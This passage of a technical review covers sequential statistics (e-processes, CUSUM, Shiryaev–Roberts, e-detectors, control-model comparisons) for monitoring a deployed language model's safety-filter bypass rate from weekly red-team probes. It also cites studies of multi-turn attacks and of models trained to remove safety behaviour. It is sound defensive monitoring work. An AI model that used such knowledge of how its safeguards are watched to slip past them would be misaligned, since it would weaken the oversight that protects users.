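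### Betting against the baseline

An e-process drops the lower limit and treats the ratio as a bettor's wealth. The bettor starts with 1 unit and bets that the true rate is higher than 2%, at odds that would be fair if it were exactly 2%. Each result multiplies the bettor's wealth by a factor. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, gives the same interpretation, in which large winnings in a game that should be fair are evidence that the assumption behind the odds is wrong.

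In the example, a success doubles the wealth and a failure multiplies it by 0.9796. At a true rate of 2%, the average factor is

$$0.02\times 2+0.98\times 0.9796=1$$

so the bettor expects neither to gain nor to lose. At any lower rate the bettor expects to lose. These factors are the ones in Wald's ratio, which is no accident. Ramdas and colleagues explain that when both hypotheses are exact, the likelihood ratio is the bet that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run if the alternative is true.

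A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 turns the wealth into a test. Ville's inequality states that if nothing has changed, the chance that the wealth $W_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$:

$$P\left(\text{there is a time } t \text{ with } W_t\ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right)\le\alpha$$

A bettor in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20. If the chance were higher, the bettor could stop on reaching 20 and would have more than 1 unit on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. A team that raises an alarm only at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often it checks and even if it hasn't decided in advance when to stop.

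Now take the 17 bypasses. If the bettor starts the week with 1 unit, the wealth at the end is

$$2^{17}\times 0.9796^{483}\approx 6.2$$

That wealth is well short of 20. With 19 bypasses in the same week it would be about 26, and with 20 bypasses about 53. The reciprocal of the wealth is a p-value that remains valid at any time, so the 17 bypasses have a p-value of about 16%, compared with 2.6% from the one-off binomial test. They are mild evidence of a rise.

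Choosing a better bet afterwards would not change the conclusion. The most favourable alternative in hindsight is the observed rate of 3.4%, and betting on it would have produced a wealth of only 7.9. Choosing it after seeing the data would also be invalid, a practice Ramdas and colleagues call e-hacking. The method permits looking at the data as often as one likes, but every bet must be made before the result it concerns.

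The team may, however, send another 500 probes because the first result looked suspicious, starting the new run with the wealth of 6.2. If the second run also has 17 bypasses, the wealth reaches about 38 and the alarm goes off. If it has 10, the wealth drops to about 0.26.

A bet on 4% can also miss small rises. It makes money in the long run only if the true rate is above about 2.9%, so a lasting move to 2.5% would probably go unnoticed. The usual remedy is to divide the starting money among bets on several rates, such as 2.5%, 3%, 4% and 6%, and add up the winnings. The average of fair bets is also fair, so the 5% limit still holds.

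### When the guarantee fails

The 5% limit depends on each new probe having a chance of success no higher than the baseline, given everything observed so far. The results don't otherwise need to be independent. The methods in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) rely on the closely related condition that each observation has the same mean given the past.

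The guarantee fails if the baseline is even slightly too low. Suppose the team believes the true rate is 2%, but it has always been 2.5%. The bets then slightly favour the bettor, and the best general limit on the chance of reaching 20 rises from 5% to about 30%. If the true rate has always been 3%, the bettor's wealth is certain to reach 20 eventually, even though the rate has not changed.

Most teams have only an estimate of their baseline. Ten earlier weeks with 100 bypasses in 5,000 independent probes give 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 2.4%. A cautious team can bet against 2.4% instead of 2%. The 17 bypasses then produce a wealth of only 2.0, so allowing for uncertainty in the baseline removes most of the evidence of a rise. The team must also add the small chance that the true baseline was above 2.4% to its false-alarm risk.

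Templates cause a less obvious violation. In the example with 25 newly drawn templates and a correlation of 0.1, a template's first request has a 2% chance of success. If it succeeds, the next request in the same template has an 11.8% chance. The bettor still gets the odds for 2%, which are no longer fair, and expects to gain 10%. In this example, the wealth ends the first week at 20 or more about 7% of the time, which already exceeds the 5% limit that was supposed to hold however long monitoring continued.

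The repair is to place one bet per template. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) applies the same principle to surveys in which each person answers several questions, and counts respondents instead of answers. For the probes, the team could multiply its wealth by

$$1+\lambda(\bar{x}-0.02)$$

after each template, where $\bar{x}$ is the share of its requests that succeeded. The team picks the stake $\lambda$ before seeing the results, between 0 and 50 so that the wealth can't become negative. However strongly the requests within a template depend on one another, this bet stays fair as long as the next template's expected success rate is 2%.

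Using the same probe set every week poses a different problem, because some probes are easier than others. If the easy ones come first, the wealth may rise sharply early in the run even if the system hasn't changed. The team can avoid this by updating the wealth only after a complete run. If the answers are independent, differences between probes can then only lower the expected wealth, so the 5% limit still holds.

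### Intervals that hold at every look

A team usually also wants to know what the rate is now. An ordinary 95% confidence interval covers the true rate 95% of the time when the sample size is fixed in advance. If the team recalculates the interval after every batch, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate grows with each batch. A 95% confidence sequence avoids this problem because it is a series of intervals that, with at least 95% probability, all contain the true rate.

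Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct one by betting against every possible rate in parallel. For each candidate rate $m$, a separate bettor starts with 1 unit and plays at odds that are fair for $m$. The interval at time $t$ contains all the candidates whose bettors have not made enough money to refute them:

$$C_t=\{m: W_t(m)<1/\alpha\}$$

The bettor who plays against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake, so the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being ruled out. For yes-or-no data, *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes a scheme that needs only constant computation for each new result.

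If every bettor spreads the money evenly over all alternatives from 0 to 100%, the interval after 17 bypasses in 500 runs is 1.2% to 7.3%. This is about 1.8 times as wide as the one-off interval of 2.0% to 5.4%, which fits the range of 1.5 to 2 that Ramdas and colleagues report for such methods. Bettors who concentrate on rates below 10% would produce a somewhat narrower interval. The sequence assumes a constant rate, so it is best suited to describing a stable period, such as the baseline.

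### What the protection costs

At a given sample size, wider intervals reduce a test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real change. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, simulated a simple test of an average and chose an effect that the ordinary fixed-sample test detected 90% of the time. A representative e-process detected it only 44% of the time. Holmes and Walker say such methods often need nearly twice as much data to match the ordinary test.

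Other comparisons show smaller losses. In *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), the sequential method had 73% power at a sample size where the fixed test had 95%. In a simulated drug trial in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), the e-value method had 72.3% power, while a group-sequential design with 20 looks had 86.1%. A group-sequential design sets the number of looks in advance and uses stricter thresholds for them. The paper recommends this design when the schedule is stable, and e-values when people may look at the data or change course at unplanned times.

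Ramdas and colleagues accept a loss at a fixed sample size, but argue that comparing at a fixed size is a poor way to judge a method that can stop early. They report that the average time to a decision is about the same as for the fixed test, or shorter. The example supports them, since at a true rate of 4%, a bettor who starts with 1 unit needs around 400 probes on average to reach 20, while a fixed test that misses one rise in five needs 425.

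The loss also depends on the betting strategy. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) studies trials that compare a count of successes with a known rate, as the weekly bypass test does. With bets tuned for power within a limited number of observations, these designs could detect more than the standard binomial test, but the wealth can then no longer be read simply as a ratio of probabilities.

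Holmes and Walker propose to keep the ordinary test and predict its result. After each observation, their method calculates the probability that the planned test will end in a rejection if the remaining data come from an unchanged system, and it stops once that probability passes a threshold. In their examples, the method needs at most about 2% more data to match the power of the fixed test, and it typically saves 20 to 25% when there is a real effect. It could shorten a confirmation run of 500 probes, but it doesn't suit weekly monitoring of a deployed model because it requires a planned final sample size.

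Weekly monitoring methods can be compared fairly only if they limit false alarms over the same period. If the true rate doubles just as the bettor starts with 1 unit, the bettor's wealth is at least 20 at the end of the first week about 62% of the time. The plain threshold of 17 would catch the doubling that week 78% of the time, but it has a 74% chance of a false alarm each year. The corrected threshold of 22 would catch it 35% of the time.

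The bettor's advantage disappears if the change comes later. An ordinary week with 10 bypasses shrinks the wealth to about 4% of its previous value. After four such weeks, only about three millionths of a unit remain, and a doubled rate would need about four more weeks to raise the wealth to 20. A single e-process that starts on the day of release is therefore a poor detector of a change six months later. CUSUM, a cumulative-sum test, addresses this weakness by restarting whenever the evidence turns negative.

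## When did the rate change, and how soon can a test notice?

An e-process that starts at 1 on release day falls to about $10^{-11}$ after eight ordinary weeks. If the true bypass rate then doubles, a typical week multiplies the e-process by about 53. At that rate, it takes more than six weeks to return to 1 and a little over seven to reach 20.

The remedy is to top the bettor up to 1 unit whenever the wealth falls below that. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, trace the method to a procedure that E. S. Page published in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. On a logarithmic scale, 1 unit of wealth becomes zero, and the rule is

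$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the result of probe $t$, and $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the probabilities of that result under the old and new rates. The sum starts at zero, and the team raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold $b$.

The same rule also follows from treating the date of the change as unknown. The team could take every possible date, add up the log-likelihood ratios from that date to the present, and keep the largest total. The recursion computes exactly this total while storing only the previous value of $S$.

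### Working through 2% against 4%

To detect a rise in the bypass rate from 2% to 4%, the test adds $\ln 2$, or 0.693, to the sum for each successful bypass and subtracts 0.0206 for each failed attempt. One success therefore offsets about 34 failures. At a true rate of 2%, the sum falls by an average of 0.0063 per probe and keeps returning to zero. At 4%, it rises by an average of 0.0079 per probe.

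The week with 17 bypasses adds

$$17\times 0.693-483\times 0.0206\approx 1.8$$

An ordinary week subtracts 3.2 from the sum, so if the next week has 10 bypasses, the sum goes back to zero and the earlier 17 no longer affect it.

The threshold depends on how often the team will tolerate a false alarm. The average run length is the expected number of probes before an alarm if nothing ever changes. Wang and Xie show that it is at least $e^b$ for a CUSUM with threshold $b$. Each time the sum leaves zero, a new bet begins with 1 unit, and the chance that a fair bet reaches $e^b$ before it falls below its starting stake is at most $e^{-b}$. A false alarm therefore takes at least $e^b$ bets on average, and each bet uses at least one probe. A threshold of $\ln(50{,}000)$, about 10.8, guarantees an average of at least 50,000 probes between false alarms, or 100 weeks at 500 probes a week.

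The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain per probe. For a lasting rise to 4%, that is 10.8/0.0079, or about 1,360 probes, just under three weeks of testing. The true average is slightly lower, around 1,270, because the resets cancel some of the early losses.

A change in the bypass rate takes much longer to detect when bypasses are rarer. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, a success still adds 0.693, but the average gain per probe is only 0.00039. With the same threshold, the delay is about 28,000 probes, or more than a year at 500 a week. In both cases the team needs to see about 55 bypasses, since most of the information comes from successes, and collecting that many takes more probes when the filters are better.

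### How loose the guarantee is

The 50,000 probes are a lower bound, and a very loose one in this example. Wang and Xie also give a sharper approximation, which accounts for how long each bet lasts and how far the sum overshoots the threshold. It gives about ten million probes, or roughly 380 years of weekly testing. A threshold of about 5.6 would be enough for a true average of 100 weeks, and would cut the delay from 1,270 probes to about 600.

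The lower threshold is only safe if the team knows its baseline well. If the rate has always been 2.5% instead of the assumed 2%, a threshold of 5.6 would produce a false alarm about every 13 weeks, compared with about every 150 weeks for a threshold of 10.8.

A team that updates the sum only once a week, after each complete run, can get the same guarantee from a threshold of $\ln(100)$, or 4.6, because the bound depends on the number of updates, not probes. Two weeks with 17 bypasses each would bring the sum to 3.6, and a third such week would trigger the alarm. If the true rate doubles, the alarm takes just under two weeks on average. Weekly updating also suits a team that sends the same 500 probes every time, because the order of easy and hard probes doesn't affect the weekly sum.

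Even with a true average of 100 weeks between false alarms, there is about a 40% chance of one in any given year, because the gaps vary a great deal. This is a weaker guarantee than the e-process gives, which is at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that a team can keep the stronger guarantee by giving each new bet a smaller stake, so that the stakes never total more than 1 unit. However, the detection delay then grows with the time since launch.

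Reducing false alarms adds little delay. Multiplying the average run length between false alarms by ten raises the threshold by 2.3, so detecting a doubled rate takes about 290 more probes.

### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the delay of any detection rule has a floor. If the average run length is at least $\gamma$, then for large $\gamma$ the worst-case delay is at least about

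$$\frac{\log\gamma}{D},\qquad D=p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-p_1)\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the old rate and $p_1$ the new one. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easy the two rates are to tell apart, and it equals the average gain of 0.0079 per probe in the example. Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches this floor as $\gamma$ grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, and not only for very long run lengths. The simple formula is more limited. At a true run length of 50,000 probes it gives 1,360, more than twice what a well-tuned CUSUM needs.

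In these proofs, "worst case" means that the change comes at the least favourable moment, after the least favourable results. For CUSUM, that is when the sum is at zero. If the sum is already at 3 when the change comes, the alarm comes sooner.

The proofs assume that the team knows both rates exactly, that the probes are independent, and that the rate changes once and stays at its new level. None of this is quite true of a deployed model. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026), which proposes using CUSUM alarms to trigger escalation inside an organisation, states the most important condition, which is that the sum must add up true log-likelihood ratios. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) shows how much a wrong model of the data can delay detection. The task was to detect when a language model starts to make things up, checking one word fragment at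 a time. A CUSUM that assumed bell-shaped distributions for 33 measurements needed 41 fragments, while the theoretical minimum was 1.3.

Each yes-or-no probe has a Bernoulli distribution, so the main risks are a wrong baseline and correlated successes. If the probes share templates, the team should replace the log-likelihood ratio with one bet per template because, as in an e-process, probes from the same template may not be independent.

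### Other ways to watch the rate

CUSUM is one of several methods, and they differ in what the team has to specify in advance:

| Method | What the team must specify | What it detects best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shewhart chart | A limit for a single reading | A large jump, even a brief one |
| Exponentially weighted average | A limit and a weight for recent readings | A modest shift that lasts |
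| CUSUM | The old rate and one new rate | A lasting step to about that new rate |
| Generalised likelihood ratio | The old rate | A lasting step of unknown size |
| Bayesian detection | The old rate, likely new rates and how often changes happen | A change at a time when the team has reason to expect one |
| E-detector | An upper limit on the old rate, and a set of bets | A lasting rise when the old rate fluctuates below its limit |

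Walter Shewhart introduced his charts for factories in the 1920s. They test each reading separately, as does the weekly threshold of 22 bypasses that kept the risk of a false alarm below 5% a year. *SafeAnchor* (2026) uses this type of rule during successive rounds of fine-tuning. After each round, it measures the share of 200 harmful requests that the model refuses, and it triggers a short repair if that share has fallen too far below its original level.

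An unchanged 2% rate reaches 22 bypasses about once in 1,650 weeks. A CUSUM that adds up evidence after every probe has the same frequency of false alarms at a threshold of about 8.3. Their average delays differ most for small rises:

| True rate after the change | Weekly threshold of 22 | CUSUM set for 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 9,900 probes | 3,800 probes |
| 4% | 1,400 probes | 960 probes |
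| 10% | 500 probes | 170 probes |

For a jump to 10%, there is a gain only if the team spreads its probes over the week. If it sends all 500 in an hour, both methods raise the alarm after the same run.

An exponentially weighted average gives recent weeks more weight without discarding the earlier ones:

$$E_t=\lambda x_t+(1-\lambda)E_{t-1}$$

Here $x_t$ is the week's count. With $\lambda=0.2$, the average varies by chance about a third as much as the weekly count, so a limit three standard deviations above the baseline is about 13.1 bypasses. The week with 17 raises the average only from 10 to 11.4. If the rate doubles, the average would typically pass the limit in the second week, and if it rises to 3%, in the fifth. The team usually has to find the right limit by simulation because successive averages are strongly correlated.

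CUSUM's main weakness is that it needs a specific new rate. The score of a CUSUM set for 4% rises on average only if the true rate is above 2.9%. The generalised likelihood ratio avoids this by searching for the best-fitting new rate as well as the best-fitting date. Wang and Xie note that the search usually needs more computing as the data accumulate, although this is less of a problem for simple data such as yes-or-no results. A common shortcut is to search only a recent window. By their rule, the window must hold at least $\log\gamma/D$ probes for the smallest change of interest. For a rise from 2% to 3% and a run length $\gamma$ of 50,000, that is about 4,900 probes, or nearly ten weeks.

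The search also slows detection somewhat. Shin and colleagues simulated a rate that rose from 50% to 60%, with an average of 500 observations between false alarms. The worst average delay was 91.3 observations for a CUSUM set to the new rate and 123.7 for the generalised likelihood ratio. Both simulated rates are far higher than a typical bypass rate, so the size of the gap may differ for a team that monitors rare bypasses.

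### A probability that the rate has changed

CUSUM and its relatives don't give the probability that a change has happened. A Bayesian method does, but the team has to say how likely a change was beforehand. Let $\rho$ be the chance of a change before each weekly run and $L_t$ the likelihood ratio for that week's results. The odds that the rate has already changed are then

$$O_t=\frac{O_{t-1}+\rho}{1-\rho}\,L_t$$

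Suppose changes happen about once in 50 weeks, so $\rho$ is 2%. A week with exactly 17 bypasses has a likelihood ratio of 6.2. If the odds that a change has happened start at zero, the probability of a change is about 11% after one such week, 48% after two in a row and 86% after three. The 11% is lower than the 38% for all weeks with 17 or more bypasses because that group includes weeks with much higher counts.

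If the developer released a large update the day before and the team thinks such updates weaken the filters 30% of the time, the same 17 bypasses give a 73% probability that the filters weakened. This method is useful when the team has records of how earlier updates turned out. Without them, the result depends heavily on a guess about how often updates weaken the filters. Fuller versions, known as Bayesian online change-point detection, keep a probability for every possible date of the last change and average over many possible new rates.

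Wang and Xie describe a related method that needs no prior, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. It emerges from the Bayesian approach as changes become extremely rare. CUSUM keeps the best total over all possible dates, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them:

$$M_t=L_t\,(M_{t-1}+1)$$

In betting terms, the bettor receives one more unit before every probe and adds it to the current stake.

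### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues generalise both procedures into e-detectors. An e-detector is a running score. If nothing has changed, its expected value when the team stops is at most the expected number of probes so far, whatever rule the team uses to stop. If a team raises an alarm when the score reaches 50,000, false alarms will therefore take at least 50,000 probes on average to occur.

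This guarantee holds even if the old rate varies. Probes may differ in their chance of success, and that chance may depend on earlier results, as long as it never exceeds 2% given everything before the probe. The ordinary CUSUM theory assumes identical, independent probes. The e-detector can therefore handle a mix of easier and harder probes, but a probe with a chance of success above 2% breaks the condition unless the bet accounts for that probe's difficulty.

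Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form when the team can't work out an exact threshold for CUSUM. At any threshold, its score reaches the alarm level at least as early as CUSUM's. In the 2% against 4% example, the Shiryaev–Roberts score reaches 50,000 after roughly 700 probes, compared with 1,270 for CUSUM at the same guaranteed run length. The Shiryaev–Roberts form's true average run length is only about a quarter above the guarantee, so it adds much less unnecessary delay.

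One example uses the points differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team that improved sharply after LeBron James returned in 2014. With a guaranteed average of 1,000 games between false alarms, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised its alarm on 10 March 2015, and the CUSUM version with the same threshold did so on 6 February 2016.

An e-detector can also average over many possible new rates, so we don't have to assume the new rate is 4%. In the simulation with rates of 50% and 60%, the Shiryaev–Roberts version assumed only that the new rate was between 51% and 99%, and it used the simple threshold without tuning. Its delays were still competitive with those of the CUSUM that was given the true new rate, and they were often shorter for late changes.

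### A sudden step and a slow climb

All the delays so far assume that the rate jumps, but a slow climb is harder to catch. Suppose the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, from 2% to 4% over 20 weeks. Leaving chance aside, a CUSUM set for 4% stays near zero until the rate passes 2.9% in the ninth week, and it reaches the alarm threshold of 10.8 in the seventeenth. Chance fluctuations would usually trigger the alarm somewhat earlier, but the wait is still several times as long as for a sudden doubling.

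A CUSUM set for 3% starts to rise when the bypass rate reaches about 2.5%, which happens in the fifth week of the climb. It is slower to detect large jumps, so a team that expects both climbs and jumps can run several CUSUMs side by side, an option Wang and Xie also list. Each one adds false alarms, so the thresholds have to be higher.

A team that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow climb in the bypass rate. If it compares each week with the average of the previous four weeks, the difference in this example is never more than about a quarter of a percentage point, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. The baseline should come from a fixed period, and the team should change it only for a documented reason.

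The opposite case is a brief spike. If a faulty classifier lets through 25 bypasses one week and the developer repairs it before the next, a weekly threshold of 22 catches the spike, but a CUSUM with a threshold of 10.8 typically rises to about 7.5 and falls back without an alarm.

### Dating the change

An alarm comes later than the change that caused it, so to find the cause, the team needs a separate estimate of when the rate changed. The usual estimate is the last time the sum was at zero before the alarm. If the rate jumped from one known value to another, this is also the date that makes the data most probable. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the same rule to find where in a prompt an automatically generated attack begins.

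The estimate of the change date is rough because nearby dates fit the data almost equally well. In the example, the data are about half as probable under a date 100 probes too early as under the true date. They are typically about 24 times less probable under a date a week too early, and about 53 times less probable under a date a week too late.

The team can turn this into a range by keeping every date whose likelihood is at least one-fortieth of the highest. If a change has happened and both rates are correct, the range misses the true date at most 5% of the time, because Ville's inequality limits the chance of a miss to 2.5% on each side. In the example, the range covers roughly two weeks of probing. If the team probes on only one day a week, it also has to allow for the days between runs.

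Probes sent after the alarm hardly narrow the range of possible dates for the change. They give a clearer estimate of the current rate, 4%, but almost all the evidence about the date comes from probes sent around the time of the change. The team would have needed more probes from that period to date the change more precisely.

A two-week range can contain several changes to a deployed system, since Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. A release that falls inside the range is therefore only a possible cause. A slow climb has no single date of change. In the example of the 20-week climb, the last reset would fall around the ninth week, even though the rate began to rise in the first. The method also produces a date after a false alarm, when there was no change to date.

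The bypass rate measured between the last reset and the alarm also tends to overstate the new rate, because that period ends just after an unusually high share of successful bypasses. To estimate the current rate, the team should send fresh probes and count only those.

### Work on language-model streams in 2026

Most of the recent uses of these methods on language models don't monitor a weekly bypass rate. *SafeDream* (2026) runs a CUSUM inside a single conversation. It gives each turn a risk score, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds up the differences, so an attack spread over many innocent-looking turns eventually raises the sum. If the sum is high but below the alarm threshold, the system examines the conversation more closely before it decides. The study of adversarial prompts works within a single prompt and sets its threshold for classification accuracy instead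 of for an average run length. Such detectors can themselves be safety filters. They classify individual exchanges, so a team would still need a separate test to find out whether more attacks are getting past them.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) is closer to weekly probing. It uses a yes-or-no CUSUM to monitor the accuracy of companies that run openly available models, to catch any that passed an earlier check and have since got worse. The threshold is $\ln(100)$, so the general bound guarantees only 100 labelled answers between false alarms. The paper finds that the detection delay grows with the inverse square of the drop, so a drop half as large takes about four times as long to detect. The bypass example follows nearly the same pattern, since by Lorden's formula a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3.6 times as many probes to detect as a rise from 2% to 4%.

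Xie argues that deployed language models often don't fit the textbook model, which assumes one fixed distribution before the change and another after it. Each result can depend on earlier ones, and behaviour may keep shifting after the first change. Xie therefore suggests testing for a change in how each score depends on the past. After an alarm, the team may also have to suspend its old error guarantees and rebuild them from new data. Xie's discussion paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how much such a test would help.

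*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most developed experiments. All the methods so far require the team to choose in advance what to measure, but this one learns what to measure during monitoring. Before each new text or image arrives, a program uses the past stream to guess when a change happened, and trains a small classifier to tell items before that date from items after it. The program then bets that the new item will look like the later group. The return on the bet is the classifier's score for the new item minus its average score on a calibration set, which the team collected before any change.

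The program must choose each classifier without seeing the new item or the calibration set, so that its expected wealth doesn't grow while the stream is unchanged, apart from error due to the limited calibration set. The program then uses the wealth to compute a Shiryaev–Roberts score. Zhou and colleagues prove that the false-alarm guarantee holds as the calibration set grows, and in their simulations 30 calibration items were usually enough. The guarantee failed with 10 items and a target of 10,000 observations between false alarms.

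One study compared four ways of placing bets with monitors that use a fixed measure. The first learned directly from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text or image. The second passed the embeddings through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each one by a few active features. The third, the language-model version, had GPT-4.1 mini propose yes-or-no questions about what had changed and used these as bets. The fourth, the combined version, averaged the scores of the first and third. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The language-model version detected this fastest, apart from a monitor that had been given the true direction of the change, which was only slightly faster. A fixed monitor built from a written description of the same change was surprisingly slow. The combined version was fastest in two streams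 of bird photographs, one where the share with a yellow bill rose by 47 points and one where the share with a white crown rose by 65 points.

The last test used real data from a hospital system at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI tool drafts clinical notes and doctors correct them. The vendor had updated its model in February 2026 without saying what had changed. The combined version and the one that learned directly from embeddings detected the update fastest, probably because the update altered the notes in many ways at once. The version using the proposed questions was slower but showed more about what had changed. The share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical information, as measured by one question, fell from 93% to 60%. The doctors also reported that the notes had improved.

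The changes in these tests are very large for a bypass rate. The artificial ones were between 36 and 65 percentage points, compared with 2 points in the example. A calibration set of 30 would also be far too small if the program bet directly on whether an answer is a bypass. At a 2% rate, 30 answers contain no bypass about 55% of the time. The calibration average would then be zero, so every later bypass would win money and other answers would lose none, making a false alarm inevitable. A team would need thousands of calibration answers for such a rare event.

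The method seems more useful for logged traffic, or for the full text of answers to probes, where it could show that the model has started giving a new kind of answer. The language model that answers the yes-or-no questions must stay the same, since a change in how it labels texts would look like a change in the stream. Zhou and colleagues caution that the questions may identify something that only accompanies the real cause, so an expert still has to investigate.

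## Did the model or its filters change?

An alarm shows that the measured bypass rate has probably risen, but not whether the deployed system changed or only the test did. To find out, the team can send the same probes in the same week to a control model, which has frozen weights and settings. It then compares the change in the control with the change in the target, the deployed system it is monitoring. Economists call this method difference in differences:

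$$\Delta=(T_1-T_0)-(C_1-C_0)$$

$T$ and $C$ are the bypass rates of the target and the control, with subscript 0 for the reference week and 1 for the new week. Suppose both models start with 10 bypasses in 500 probes (2%). If the target rises to 20 (4%) while the control stays at 10, $\Delta$ is 2 percentage points, and the team should look for a change in the deployed system. If the control also rises to 20, $\Delta$ is zero, and a fault in the test is more likely. For example, the judge may have started counting more answers as bypasses, or someone may have raised the retry limit.

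The control adds noise. If the probes are independent, the 2-point result has a 95% interval of −0.7 to 4.7 points, compared with −0.1 to 4.1 for the target's change alone. The team would need about two-thirds more probes per run to regain the original precision. When both models' bypass rates rise to 4%, the result is zero, plus or minus about 3 points, so the filters may have weakened as well.

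A team can remove most of the control's noise by running the control on the team's own hardware with random sampling turned off. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested small open models this way in *The Date You Didn't Set* and got byte-identical answers when they kept the whole setup fixed. Such a control also helps the team narrow down a fault. If the control gives the same answers as before but its count rises from 10 to 17, the scoring must have changed. If the answers differ, the cause is more likely to be in the prompts, settings or software.

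### When the control misleads

Difference in differences assumes that a fault in the test moves both rates by the same amount, which is safest when the two models start with similar bypass rates. Suppose the control is an older model with a rate of 20%, and the test software starts sending each probe twice. If the tries are independent and each model's probes all have the same chance of success, the target rises from 2% to 4% and the control from 20% to 36%. $\Delta$ is then −14 points, as if the target's filters had become much stronger.

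Comparing ratios works better in this case, because the target's rate has grown by a factor of 1.98 and the control's by 1.8. But ratios mislead if the fault is that the judge starts misreading 2% of harmless answers as bypasses. The target again rises to about 4% while the control rises only to 21.6%, which are similar increases in percentage points but very different ratios. A control that starts near 2% gives roughly the right answer for both faults.

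Even then, a new judge might misread the target's long, cautious replies while still scoring the control's short refusals correctly. The team can check for this by calculating $\Delta$ over weeks when it knows the target didn't change. The results should then scatter around zero. The team can also add a second control from another developer. If the two controls' results diverge, at least one is a poor guide to how the test affects the target.

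The control also detects changes only in the parts of the test that both models share. For example, if the developer moves the team's account into a programme with looser classifiers, the target's bypass rate rises and the control's does not, even though ordinary users still have the same filters.

### Running two versions side by side

A developer has access to a better control, which is the previous version of its own product. It can send the same probes to the old and new versions in the same week and score all the answers with the same judge. It can also swap the model and the classifiers separately. The table shows invented results for 500 probes:

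| | Old classifiers | New classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 10 bypasses | 18 bypasses |
| New model | 11 bypasses | 20 bypasses |

Here, most of the rise comes from the new classifiers. The counts are noisy, so the gap between 10 and 11 means nothing by itself. But the developer can repeat the probes that got through in each run to see whether the result holds.

Richter and colleagues developed an audit test for this kind of comparison. They had two users in mind: a developer who keeps training a model after its safety evaluation, and a regulator who certified a version and wants to know whether the service still behaves like it. Both versions answer the same stream of prompts, and a scoring program gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. A small neural network $\phi$ learns from earlier prompts how the two sets of scores differ. It then bets on the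 next prompt, and the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

where $b$ is the old version's score and $b'$ the new one's. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the amount of change that the auditor is willing to accept. It limits the distance between the two versions, which is the largest average gap that any permitted network could find between their scores. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the numerator averages at most $1+\epsilon$, which is never more than $e^\epsilon$, so the bettor can't expect to gain. The wealth is therefore an e-process, so an alarm at 20 units has the usual 5% limit on false alarms.

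They first tested the method with no tolerance on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. They made ten altered versions of each model by training away its safety behaviour to different degrees, and measured how toxic the answers were. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts for versions that differed more. When they compared each original model with itself using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

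The auditor still has to choose the tolerance. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set it at 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. The test then detected all five versions that they had trained on unrelated tasks, such as translation and code description. This training had made the model more toxic, in one case more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. At larger tolerances, two settings each produced false alarms in 3 of 24 runs, above the 5% limit. If the true rate is 5%, each setting has about a 12% chance of producing three or more false alarms, so this is only weak evidence against the guarantee.

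The experiments tested toxicity and translation quality, not bypasses, and rare yes-or-no results are harder for this method. Suppose the old version has a 2% bypass rate and the new one 4%, and the two versions' answers are independent. With no tolerance and the best possible fixed bet, the wealth takes about 860 prompts to reach 20. If instead every old bypass still works, it takes about 220. The network also has to learn the bet from data, so the real numbers would be higher.

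A tolerance of one percentage point would make the rise from 2% to 4% almost undetectable when the answers are independent. Each prompt divides the wealth by $e^{0.01}$, a loss of about 1%, even when both versions refuse, as they nearly always do. The best bet gains only about 0.35% per prompt before this loss, so the wealth shrinks towards zero. A team that counts rare bypasses should use a much smaller tolerance or score answers on a finer scale than yes or no.

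Richter and colleagues also caution that the test is not designed to find highly isolated changes. If an update lets through one attack family that makes up 1% of the prompts, the overall scores hardly change.

### Unannounced changes behind an interface

Outside testers usually can't run the old version of a model, and they may not know that a new one exists. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) drew attention to the problem in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks and reported large differences, some for the worse. Many readers concluded that the models had become less capable.

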